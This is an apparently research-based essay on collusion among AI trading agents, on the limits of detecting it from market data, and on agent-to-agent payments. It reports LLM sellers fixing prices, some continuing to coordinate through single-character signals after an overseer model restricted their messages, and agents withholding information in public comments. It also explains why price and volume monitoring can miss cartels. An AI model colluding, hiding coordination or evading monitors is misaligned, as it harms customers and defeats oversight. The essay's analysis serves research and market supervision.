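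The researchers then added an overseer, another language model that read the messages, and warned the sellers that colluding would cost them their licences. If the overseer gave the messages its highest collusion score, every later message was limited to five characters. The average trade price fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single characters such as "~" for holding prices and "↓" for lowering them. In other sessions, the sellers' chief executive told them in a note that the company tracked the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were poor. The trade price rose to $96.26, and adding the overseer barely changed it.

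Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers who each trade one lot, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand. At $96, the sellers took most of the gain from each trade, which they could have done without colluding. The chief executive's note also gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price. The sellers' messages, in which they openly discussed what to charge, are better evidence of coordination, but market data would not include them.

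### Traders that share little of what they know

Galanis studied whether agents can work out what other traders know. Three agents traded a contract that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each had a private clue, and the three clues together determined the answer. A formula moved the price after every order, so a trader who saw the price rise could infer that somebody had a clue pointing to yes. In some markets the agents could also post public comments.

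Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at four levels of difficulty. At the two easiest levels, the median market priced the correct answer at almost 1. The median price fell to 0.73 at the third level and to 0.5, no better than chance, at the hardest. The hardest level required an agent to reason about what a second trader had concluded from a third trader's actions. People also tend to fail at about that depth of reasoning.

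Public comments did not make prices more accurate. In 99 per cent of markets, the agents on average held information back, as measured by public comments that were much shorter than their private notes and different in content. This measure is loose, because a short comment can leave things out without any intention to hide them. Each agent did have its own motive to hide information, since a trader who reveals its clue gives up the profit from trading on it.

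The agents were also poor at planning ahead. They tended to reveal more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even in markets that ran for all nine rounds. A cartel that relies on future punishment would need agents that plan better.

Galanis's agents produced uninformative prices because they could not follow one another's reasoning. They were not holding back together, as Dou and colleagues' traders were, so a supervisor cannot treat an uninformative price as a sign of collusion.

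### Copies of one model

Two firms that buy the same model may in effect be using the same decision-maker. If their prompts and data are alike, both copies choose from the same set of likely answers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* put four sellers in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market. Sellers running Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at a price of 2.50 in all 220 of their openings, and sellers running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00 in all 220 of theirs. There was no history to react to in the first period, so sellers running the same model matched prices without responding to each other.

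This is correlation with a common cause, and it differs from collusion in how other sellers respond when one changes its behavior. If a firm rewrites its prompt and cuts its price, a rival's copy of the same model that only shares its habits has no particular reason to punish it. Identical actions can occur with or without collusion. In the Kyle market, two competing traders place identical orders, and two cartel members also place identical orders, though smaller ones.

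Copies of the same model can also keep prices at a level that hurts all of them. In 4 of the 20 markets where all four sellers ran Gemini, the price stayed at 3.00, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

A shared starting point can still make coordination easier, because the sellers don't have to search for a common price. Markets made up only of Claude sellers settled on one within 10 to 15 periods and reached an average Δ of 0.79, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the cartel profit. Gemini markets averaged 0.72 and DeepSeek markets 0.24. Markets of GPT-5-nano sellers averaged −0.15, but their prices had drifted above the monopoly level, so they would have looked competitive to anyone who checked only profits. Whether copies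 of the same model earn collusive profits therefore depends heavily on the model.

### Mixed populations

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences between sellers lower prices. They ran each pairing of sellers ten times with DeepSeek-R1 models for up to 1,000 periods, and repeated some pairings five times with GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices in two-seller markets, relative to the competitive price. A "patient" agent was told to value future profit, and a "short-sighted" one to consider only the current period.

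| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% | −29% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | +21% | not tested |
| A language model and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | +8% | not tested |

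Different goals and unequal data weakened coordination, but a difference in model size did not. When the models differed in size, the larger one tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent disrupts collusion entirely. Prices in those runs never settled, but they still ended about as far above the competitive level as in the runs with unequal data.

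They also report that collusion fades as the number of sellers grows, with prices 11 per cent above the competitive level for four sellers and 3 per cent for five. But they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers enter. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which uses the same demand formula, gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers. The four-seller price of 1.63 was therefore about 23 per cent above the competitive level, much the same as with two sellers. For five sellers the formula gives 1.31, so their price of 1.51 was about 15 per cent above it. Adding sellers did slow coordination, but it protected customers less than they report.

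Mixing models from different providers has no consistent effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each of 11 combinations and found no significant difference overall between mixed and uniform markets. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a Δ of 0.92, higher than either model achieved alone, while a market with one seller from each of the four providers averaged 0.02. Gemini raised prices because it started highest and stopped cutting early, yet it earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers it was paired with, which priced slightly below it. An investigator looking for the firm with the highest profit could miss the one whose software had raised the price. In the product-division experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

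### Results with newer models

Newer systems have replaced most of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The double-auction results come only from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 in 21 runs that used the warning about profitability. Prices averaged 1.79, and average profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.43. GPT-4's Δ had been close to 1 with the same warning and about 0.55 with the reminder about undercutting. GPT-5.2 was less effective at keeping prices high, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

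Galanis ran another 576 prediction markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than those in the earlier markets in the three easier settings but not in the hardest, where prices were near 0.5 instead of strongly favoring the wrong outcome. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment published by the company Andon Labs in 2026, in which models that could communicate did so to collude.

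The most recent tests, in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (September 2026), used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting. None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and the results don't show whether those models would collude more or less. GPT-5.2 colluded less than GPT-4, but GPT-5-mini raised prices much further than DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5-mini was also very sensitive to instructions. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell almost to cost, although a similar ban had failed in the product-division experiment.

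## Why prices and total volume can hide coordination

Researchers could see every order an agent sent in these simulations, and often its notes too. Supervisors of a real market mostly see prices and total volumes. Those figures depend on the traders' goals, the market's rules and how much people trade for unrelated reasons, so very different traders can produce similar figures. In the Kyle market, a cartel and a pair of competitors can even produce prices and order flow that no statistical test can tell apart.

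### Orderly prices from random traders

*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a 1989 class market in which six students bought and six sold an imaginary good. The market was part of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder had started the course because he doubted the view, held by the press and most investigators, that program trading caused the 1987 stock market crash. Each seller knew only their own costs, and each buyer only their own values. Supply and demand crossed at a price between $82 and $86, and prices quickly settled near that range even though no student knew it.

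The students then wrote programs to trade in their place. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students had traded by hand. Prices started near $100 and again settled between $82 and $86, but they varied more.

Finally, Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode gave all 12 places to copies of a one-line program. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their value, so none of them offered to trade at a loss. The program had no memory and did not try to raise its profit. Prices still moved close to the predicted range, and the traders achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

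Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure. Buyers with high values can bid high and sellers with low costs can ask low, so the traders who should trade with each other usually do, even if they choose prices at random, as long as they are barred from trading at a loss. Gains are lost mainly when someone who should have stayed out takes the place of someone who should have traded. Sunder calculates that in a simplified version of the auction, such displacement can never push efficiency below about 80 per cent. Aldridge notes that without the ban on losses, random traders do not come close to human efficiency.

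Prices near the point where supply meets demand are therefore weak evidence that traders are competing, or even that they are trying to make money. But the one-line program produced more volatile prices than either the students or their programs, so someone who watched the whole price path could have noticed a difference. Efficiency also doesn't measure how buyers and sellers divide the gains from trade, which is what members of a cartel most want to change.

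### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

A similar idea works surprisingly well on data from a real exchange. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, used a model in which all orders arrive at random. Impatient traders buy or sell immediately at the best available price. Patient traders leave offers in the order book at random prices and cancel them at random times. The model predicts the average spread, which is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price:

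spread = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ).

Here μ is the rate at which immediate orders arrive, α is the rate at which new offers arrive at each price, δ is the cancellation rate, and σ is the typical order size. The function f rises slowly, roughly as f(ε) = 0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4).

Farmer and colleagues measured these rates for 11 London stocks over 434 trading days between August 1998 and April 2000, using about six million orders and cancellations. The formula explained 96 per cent of the variation in spreads across the stocks. A companion formula explained 76 per cent of the variation in volatility, measured by how fast prices wandered. These results compare 21-month averages for only 11 stocks and do not forecast what a stock will do tomorrow. The model also has flaws, including prices that reverse direction too often, which would offer traders easy profits that do not exist in the real market.

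The model's main limitation here is that it takes the order rates as given. Suppose the firms that post offers learn to hold back together and post half as many. The rate α halves, the formula predicts a spread twice as wide, and the wider spread fits the formula as well as the old one did. Farmer and colleagues suggest that a spread wider than predicted might point to improper behavior by market makers. That check would miss any coordination that widens the spread by changing the order rates.

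### A cartel and a competitive market with the same data

We can make this argument exact in the two-trader Kyle market, with asset value v, noise trading u, order flow y and price λy. Suppose an observer sees the price and order flow in every period but never learns v. Suppose also that v and u are normally distributed with mean zero, and are independent of each other and across periods.

In the first market, the two informed traders form a cartel, and v and u each have a standard deviation of 1. Price impact stays at its competitive value, λ = √2/3, or 0.471. The cartel orders 1/(2λ) per unit of value, so

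y = 1.061v + u.

The variance of order flow is 1.061² + 1 = 2.125.

In the second market, the two informed traders compete, and v and u each have a standard deviation of s. Competitive price impact depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations. The ratio is still 1, so λ is still 0.471. The competitors together order 2/(3λ) per unit of value, which is √2, so

y = 1.414v + u.

The variance is now 2s² + s² = 3s². It equals 2.125 when s² = 0.708, which makes s = 0.842.

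| | Cartel | Competitors in a quieter market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of value and of noise trading | 1 | 0.842 |
| Informed traders' total order per unit of value | 1.061 | 1.414 |
| Variance due to informed orders | 1.125 | 1.417 |
| Variance due to noise trading | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| **Variance of order flow** | **2.125** | **2.125** |
| **Price impact, λ** | **0.471** | **0.471** |
| **Variance of the price** | **0.472** | **0.472** |
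| Informed traders' total profit per period | 0.530 | 0.334 |

A normal distribution centred on zero is completely described by its variance, so order flow follows the same distribution in both markets. The price is also the same multiple of order flow in both, so any sequence of prices and order flows is equally likely under the cartel and under competition. Economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two explanations predict the same data and therefore cannot be told apart using that data. Neither a longer record nor a more powerful detection program would help. The informed traders' profits differ, mostly because the first market is larger, but the observer cannot calculate them without knowing v.

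The result holds even if the market maker adjusts price impact, λ, to suit the cartel. λ then rises to 0.5, the cartel orders 1 per unit of value, and the variance of order flow is 2. Two competitors produce the same price impact and order-flow variance if the variance of the value is 0.75 and the variance of noise trading is 0.667. The result does require that cartel members not punish one another with bursts of aggressive trading, as the price-trigger agents of Dou and colleagues do. Such bursts break the assumption that periods are independent and could leave a pattern over time.

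An observer might also notice a change in order flow when a cartel starts, but would not know whether collusion had caused it. If the traders in the first market had been competing and then began to collude, the variance of order flow would fall from 3 to 2.125. About 106 periods would be enough to establish the fall at three standard errors, or three times the typical sampling error. But order flow would change in the same way if the traders kept competing while asset values and noise trading both became 16 per cent less variable.

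*Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets* (Back, Crotty and Li, 2017) proves a related result about how often anyone in the market has private information. In its model, a trader receives private news on some days and not on others. If news is more likely, the market maker lets prices react more strongly to orders, and the trader responds by trading less aggressively on its news. The two effects cancel exactly, so total order flow has the same distribution as noise trading alone, whether news arrives on 10 per cent of days or 50 per cent.

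Adding price data solves the problem Back and colleagues describe, because the reaction of prices to orders does change, but it doesn't help with the two markets above, where price and order flow are both already known. Back and colleagues assume a single informed trader who maximises its own profit. An investigator who doesn't know whether the informed traders are competing has one more unknown to infer from the same data.

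### How little total volume adds

Gross volume, unlike order flow, counts the size of every order regardless of direction, and it is the figure exchanges report most widely. In the Kyle market, an observer could use it to distinguish the cartel from the competitors, but only slowly.

The average size of a normally distributed order is √(2/π), or 0.798, times its standard deviation. Average gross volume per period is therefore 0.798 × (1.061 + 1) = 1.644 in the market with the cartel and 0.798 × 0.842 × (1.414 + 1) = 1.621 in the market with competitors. Volume is 1.4 per cent higher in the cartel's market, even though its members trade less, because that market has more noise trading.

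In both markets, gross volume has a standard deviation of 0.879 from one period to the next, so the error in an average over n periods is 0.879/√n. The gap between the two averages is 0.023. For the gap to be three times the error, n must be

(3 × 0.879 / 0.023)² ≈ 13,000.

With one period a day, that is about 52 years of trading. This figure assumes a test that uses only average volume. A test that also used the shape of the distribution, or compared volume with order flow in each period, would need fewer periods.

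The gap could disappear in a real market, however. The model treats all noise traders as one, but in practice many of their orders offset each other, adding to volume without changing order flow. If slightly more orders offset each other in the competitive market, average volume would match as well.

Much the same arithmetic applies to agents that trade with each other inside an existing market. Suppose daily volume has a standard deviation equal to 25 per cent of its average, and the agents' trades raise the average by a lasting 1 per cent. Establishing the rise at three standard errors takes

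(3 × 25 / 1)² = 5,625 trading days,

or about 22 years. This assumes that the days are independent and that the observer knows the old average exactly. An observer who had to estimate the old average from an equally long record would need 11,250 days before the change and another 11,250 after it. Busy days also tend to come in clusters, which lengthens the wait further.

The number of days needed to detect a rise in volume falls with the square of its size. A 5 per cent rise takes 225 days to detect, and a 10 per cent rise takes 57. Comparing volume with trading in similar assets also helps. If that comparison cut the unexplained daily variation from 25 to 5 per cent, detecting a 1 per cent rise would take 225 days instead of 5,625. Small-scale trade between agents can therefore go unnoticed in total volume for decades, but trade on the scale of a real economy could not.

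Even a clear rise in volume would not show what caused it. Duarte, Hu and Young (2017) tested PIN, a popular estimate of the probability of informed trading that researchers calculate from the numbers of buy and sell orders. They found it no more useful for spotting private information than checking whether turnover was above average. Turnover rises for many reasons unrelated to private information, and a search for agents would have the same problem because many of those rises would also be unrelated to agents.

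### When the asset's value becomes known

An observer can tell the cartel from the competitors after learning what the asset was worth, as everyone does when an option expires. The observer can then measure how much order flow rises per unit of value. This slope is 1.061 for the cartel and 1.414 for the competitors. The observer can calculate both slopes in advance, because they equal 1/(2λ) and 2/(3λ), and λ can be found from the price data.

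The error in the measured slope is the standard deviation of noise trading divided by the standard deviation of the value, and then by √n. In both markets that comes to 1/√n. The slopes differ by 0.354, so the number of periods needed at three standard errors is

(3 / 0.354)² = 72.

If the market maker adapts to the cartel, the slopes are 1 and 1.333, and the test takes about 81 periods. In the original example, the observer could also see that prices were less informative under the cartel, where the asset's value explained 53 per cent of the variation in prices, compared with 67 per cent under competition.

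Larger cartels are easier to catch with this test, because a larger number of competitors would reveal more of what they know through their trades, while a cartel of any size moves the price only halfway to the asset's value. With λ at its competitive level, the test takes 27 periods for a cartel of three and only 5 for a cartel of ten. Competition also becomes a less plausible explanation for the data as the cartel grows. Ten competitors would produce the same prices and order flow as ten colluding traders only if the standard deviation of the asset's value were 0.60 instead of 1, and anyone who knew roughly how much such assets vary in value could reject that explanation.

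The test has serious limits outside the model. A share has no final payout, so an investigator would have to use a later price in place of its value. News that arrived in the meantime would have moved that price, adding noise that pulls the measured slope towards zero. If the variance of the later news were a third of the variance of the value, two honest competitors would show a slope of 1.061, and the test could not distinguish them from a cartel. Contracts that pay out soon after people trade them, such as options on their last day of trading, are much better suited to the test.

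An investigator also cannot learn from a revealed value how many traders there were. When the market maker adapts, two cartel members together place exactly the orders that a single informed trader would, so prices, order flow, gross volume and the slope are all the same. The investigator would need account-level records to find out whether one trader or two placed the orders.

Mistaken beliefs can also lead traders to place the same orders as a cartel. Tran and Yu consider a trader that expects its only rival to trade like a monopolist. The trader's best response is to order 1/(4λ), or 0.53 per unit of value, the same as a cartel member's share. If both traders make this mistake, they produce the same data as a cartel, even though each is trying to maximise its own profit.

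### Who loses money

A cartel's extra profit must come from others in the market, so their accounts may contain evidence that market totals lack. In the first market above, the cartel earns 0.530 per period. The noise traders lose 0.471, the same amount they would lose if the two traders competed. The remaining 0.059 comes from the market maker, who would break even under competition. Tran and Yu acknowledge that the same happens in their own experiments, which keep λ fixed.

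A market maker that knew each asset's final value could therefore detect that it was losing money. But its profit varies by about 1 from period to period, so it would need about 2,600 periods to establish a loss of 0.059 at three standard errors. If ten traders colluded and λ stayed at its competitive level, the loss would be about 0.58 per period, and 45 periods would be enough. The market maker would then raise λ to protect itself, passing the cost on to the noise traders. With a cartel of two, the noise traders' losses would rise by 6 per cent, from 0.471 to 0.500. In a real market, a dealer can also lose money because it is slower than its rivals or misjudges risk, so a loss would justify an investigation but would not prove collusion.

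Noise also hides cheating from a cartel's own members, which is why price triggers failed in the noisy simulations. If one member of the two-trader cartel cheats by ordering 0.80 per unit of value instead of 0.53, the other sees only a change in total order flow. Unlike a supervisor, the other member knows v and its own order, so it can subtract the amount the cartel should have ordered. Even so, it would need 128 periods to establish lasting cheating at three standard errors. Punishing on weaker evidence would often mean punishing an innocent partner. Heavy noise therefore weakens the threat of punishment that deters members from cheating, even though it helps hide the cartel from outsiders.

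### Known informed traders in real markets

Researchers cannot yet test these ideas on a confirmed cartel of trading agents, but they can test whether public data reveal traders known to have private information, which is a simpler question. The disclosures required by American securities law allow a good test. An investor who buys more than 5 per cent of a company and wants to influence its management must file a Schedule 13D, which lists the date, price and size of every trade the investor made in the company over the previous 60 days. The filing deadline was ten days until February 2024 and is now five business days.

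According to Fos, who studied these filings with Pierre Collin-Dufresne, the investors clearly had valuable information. The average target company's shares beat the market by about 6 per cent from ten days before the filing to one day after it. Standard theory predicts that a market becomes less liquid when informed traders are active, because dealers protect themselves. Fos and Collin-Dufresne found no such drop in liquidity on the days when these investors traded. By several of the usual measures, the shares were easier to trade than normal.

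Fos offers two explanations. The investors seem to choose days when many other people are trading, which hides their orders and reduces their effect on the price. They also often post offers and wait for someone to accept them instead of buying immediately, so they supply liquidity. Share prices still rose on the days they bought, which left a trace in the price data, but the measures designed to detect informed trading indicated less of it on those days.

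In *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern reached a similar conclusion from illegal insider trades. When the inside information was about to become public, two standard measures detected the trading, the imbalance between buying and selling and the effective spread (how far trade prices are from the midpoint of the quotes). When the information would stay valuable for longer, insiders timed their trades to avoid illiquid periods, and none of the standard measures worked. Software agents can also time their trades this way, so there is no reason to expect these measures to work better on them.

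### Impossible to infer, or not yet looked for

Itay Goldstein, one of Dou's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that machines in their simulations "come to behave in a way that is difficult to detect". This can mean that the data contain no evidence of the behavior, or that nobody has yet worked out how to find it.

The failures that Fos and Ahern describe came partly from the methods used. In *Informed Trading Intensity*, Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) trained a machine-learning system on a set of known informed trades. The resulting measure rose before earnings reports, takeovers and other news. It worked because it picked up combinations of volume, volatility and informed trading that the standard formulas had missed. The information was already in the market data, but the researchers needed labelled examples to find it.

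No comparable set of labelled examples exists for collusion between trading agents. A supervisor could train a similar system on simulated cartels, but the system might learn quirks of the simulation. The equivalence in the Kyle market is a harder limit because better software cannot remove it. If a cartel and a competitive market produce the same prices and order flow, a system trained on those figures cannot tell them apart, however many examples it has. Detecting the cartel then requires other data, such as final payouts, account-level records or an event that affects some traders and not others.

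ChatGPT outages were events of this kind. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied American share trading during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that the outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and that trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent of its average level. The fall was larger for companies that had released news that day. The outages totalled only about 16 hours, far less than the 57 days in the earlier calculation for a change of this size. This was enough because the researchers knew exactly when each outage began and ended.

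Before the outages, an observer could not tell from total volume how much of it depended on ChatGPT. Trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders. The study is therefore evidence of hidden reliance on AI in a real market, but not of agents trading for themselves. This reliance also did not harm prices the way a cartel would, since Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

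Other researchers have used ChatGPT outages to study what investors buy and sell. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which small investors' trades began to follow AI readings of the news almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and stopped following them during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether ChatGPT leads small investors to trade in the same direction.

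An outage of an AI model can show that many traders depend on it, but not whether they are colluding. If their trades become less alike during the outage, they may have been getting the same advice from the model. A cartel of agents running on the model would also stop coordinating, and total volume could change by the same amount in both cases.

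## Trade between agents away from exchanges

When one agent buys directly from another, the records that remain depend mostly on how the agents pay.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an agent is writing a report for its user and needs the text of a web page it cannot open. Another agent fetches such pages for one cent, which is what the company Firecrawl charges per query, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. A standard American online card fee is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). Paying by card would therefore be impractical, because the fee would be about thirty times the price of the page.

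Agents mostly pay with stablecoins instead. These are digital tokens whose issuer aims to keep their value fixed in ordinary money. They are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Agents usually use USDC, which the company Circle issues and pegs to the dollar. The most widely used payment method is x402, which Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had long gone mostly unused. A purchase has four steps, none of which needs a person's approval.

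| Step | What happens | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The buyer searches a catalogue, such as Coinbase's Bazaar, and picks a seller | The listing is public, but the search is at most in the catalogue operator's logs |
| Price | The buyer requests the page, and the seller's server answers with code 402, a price and a wallet address | The logs of buyer and seller |
| Payment | The buyer repeats the request with a signed permission to move one cent. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee | A public ledger entry with both wallets, the amount and the time |
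| Delivery | The seller's server sends the page | The logs of buyer and seller |

The public entry doesn't show what the buyer bought, whether the page arrived or who controls the two wallets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the entry doesn't identify the payment as x402 either, because the exchange of web messages leaves no marker on the ledger and the transfer looks like any other signed USDC transfer. The entry also doesn't show whether the buyer was an agent or a simple script that sends the same request every minute. If the page never arrives, the buyer may have no remedy. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, there is no established way to reverse a failed payment once money has moved through a chain of agents paying other agents.

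Even so, x402 is the most transparent of the new payment methods. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) compares it with three others from Google, OpenAI, Stripe and their partners, and finds that only x402's full volume is directly visible on a blockchain.

### What the payment counts contain

The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that over 87 per cent were for less than 10 cents. The typical new wallet now makes its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025, and about 90 per cent of active wallets receive another deposit within a month. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers are using agents for regular work, but someone moving money between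 their own wallets to inflate the count would also fund them repeatedly and spend quickly.

Much of the traffic fits that second explanation. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. It traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went next.

| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
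|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop of linked wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To a wallet in the same linked group, from which some money left | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a wallet outside any group the researchers could link | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and all stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. An operator called lnpay had 337 wallets send 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the wallet that had funded them. This cost lnpay $6,917. Facilitators were covering the network fees, so anyone could have reproduced the entire count of 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 of the facilitators' money. Public rankings list services by number of payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate their counts. When the largest facilitator began to charge for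 each payment on 1 January 2026, activity began its longest steep fall.

Payments within a linked group may be genuine. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents would fund them all from one account, and its internal transfers could pay for real purchases. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for independent trade. The lower figure, $187,861, is the amount that services in Coinbase's catalogue received from wallets with no known link to them. The upper figure, $20.3 million, is the amount that was not provably circular. It is more than a hundred times the lower one, even though the researchers could read every transfer. Even the lower figure could be too high, because some buyers and sellers may have links that the researchers did not find.

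Hodge, who works for the analytics firm TRM Labs, tried to distinguish agents' payments from those made by scripts. He started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025. He then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. In 2026, the agents he identified moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His tests rely on wallets paying varying amounts, so they exclude any agent that keeps buying one service at one price. Hodge acknowledges that many agents may do this.

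Much larger figures usually include payments that have nothing to do with agents. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every signed USDC transfer on five blockchains in August 2026, and 88 per cent of the value went through a single contract that moves money between blockchains. Most of the small, agent-like payments came from two sources. One was a wallet on Base that had bought something from the same address for 0.7 cents about three times a second for 52 days. The other was a group of a few hundred wallets on the Polygon blockchain that were passing one-cent payments to a few dozen others. Without these two sources, about 2.2 million payments a month remained. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 that month, and fewer than 6 per cent of July's sellers received anything in August. But of the roughly 1,300 sellers that had received ten or more payments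 in July, about three-quarters were still trading a month later.

### Tracing the $24 million

An often repeated claim is that only $1.6 million to $3 million of a month's $24 million in agent payments was real. *$3B Market With $1.6M–$3M of Real Activity* reports these figures as the results of a stricter and a looser filter, and estimates that roughly 87 to 93 per cent of the volume may not have been meaningful exchange.

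The figures come from Levine, an investment partner at a16z crypto, but his account differs. Bloomberg had reported the $24 million, citing the website x402.org, for a period that ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Levine looked up the same period in blockchain data from the company Allium and found about $3 million in payments before any filtering. Lucas Shin of Artemis Analytics had built a filter to flag wallets that paid themselves or cycled money between addresses, and removing these suspected fake trades reduced the total to $1.6 million. The gap of roughly $21 million between the x402.org and Allium figures is unexplained.

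Allium's count is more believable. A total of $24 million in 30 days would account for almost half of what Hodge found on three blockchains in 16 months. The $1.6 million is less certain, because this kind of filter relies on guesses about motives. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, describes about 30 wallets on Polygon that followed a fixed routine. They could have been AI agents in a large test, or bots deployed to make a project look busy.

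### A market where people did not notice bad terms

Agents can also trade without a public ledger. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

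Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one counted. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

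The participants did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku when they ranked them without knowing which model was which. That split could be due to chance. The sample was too small to show a moderate preference, so the fairness scores are the better evidence. The participants had an advantage over ordinary customers, because Anthropic showed them all four outcomes side by side.

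Anthropic had a full transcript, but an outsider with only the payment records would have seen 69 payouts instead of 186 deals, with no sign of who had traded with whom. Each employee received one gift card for $100, plus or minus whatever their agent had earned or spent.

### Open and closed agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. A fully permeable one would be the same as agents taking part in ordinary markets, and a fully closed one would be useless because nothing of value could get out.

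One concern about permeability between the agent and human economies is contagion, such as a crash among agents that spreads to people's savings. Permeability also affects what people can see. In an open economy, agents pay human businesses in dollars, so their purchases appear in ordinary company accounts, where they look like any other customer's. In a closed economy with its own currency, internal trade never reaches those accounts, but agents must still convert money when it enters or leaves, and people can monitor those conversions.

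Bank records of conversions into and out of agent credits can't put an upper limit on the trade between agents. Suppose users convert $1,000 into credits, the credits change hands 50 times in a month, and the last holders convert them back. The bank records show $1,000 going in and $1,000 coming out, while the agents have traded $50,000 worth of services. If the currency's operator kept a complete log, a closed economy would be easier to study than an open one, but only for people with access to the log.

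A large closed economy of this kind is still hypothetical. The nearest observed case is lnpay's group of wallets, which funded its payments from $1.26 million in receipts, only $314 of which came from outside the group. Researchers could find it because it used a public ledger, but they still cannot tell whether anyone in it was buying anything.

### What national accounts record

Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out inputs that other firms use up, including most AI output, and trade between firms' agents can drop out for the same reason. Suppose a data firm sells weather records to a forecasting firm for $40,000. The forecasting firm sells demand forecasts to a chain of bakeries for $100,000, and the bakeries sell bread to households for $500,000. The firms buy nothing else. Their sales add up to $640,000, but this counts the data three times and the forecasts twice. GDP adds up each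 firm's value added, which is its sales minus the purchases it used up in production:

$40,000 + $60,000 + $400,000 = $500,000.

This equals what households paid for the bread. The table shows what happens if the firms hand some of their business to agents and the price and quantity of bread stay the same.

| Change | Recorded sales | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $640,000 | $500,000 |
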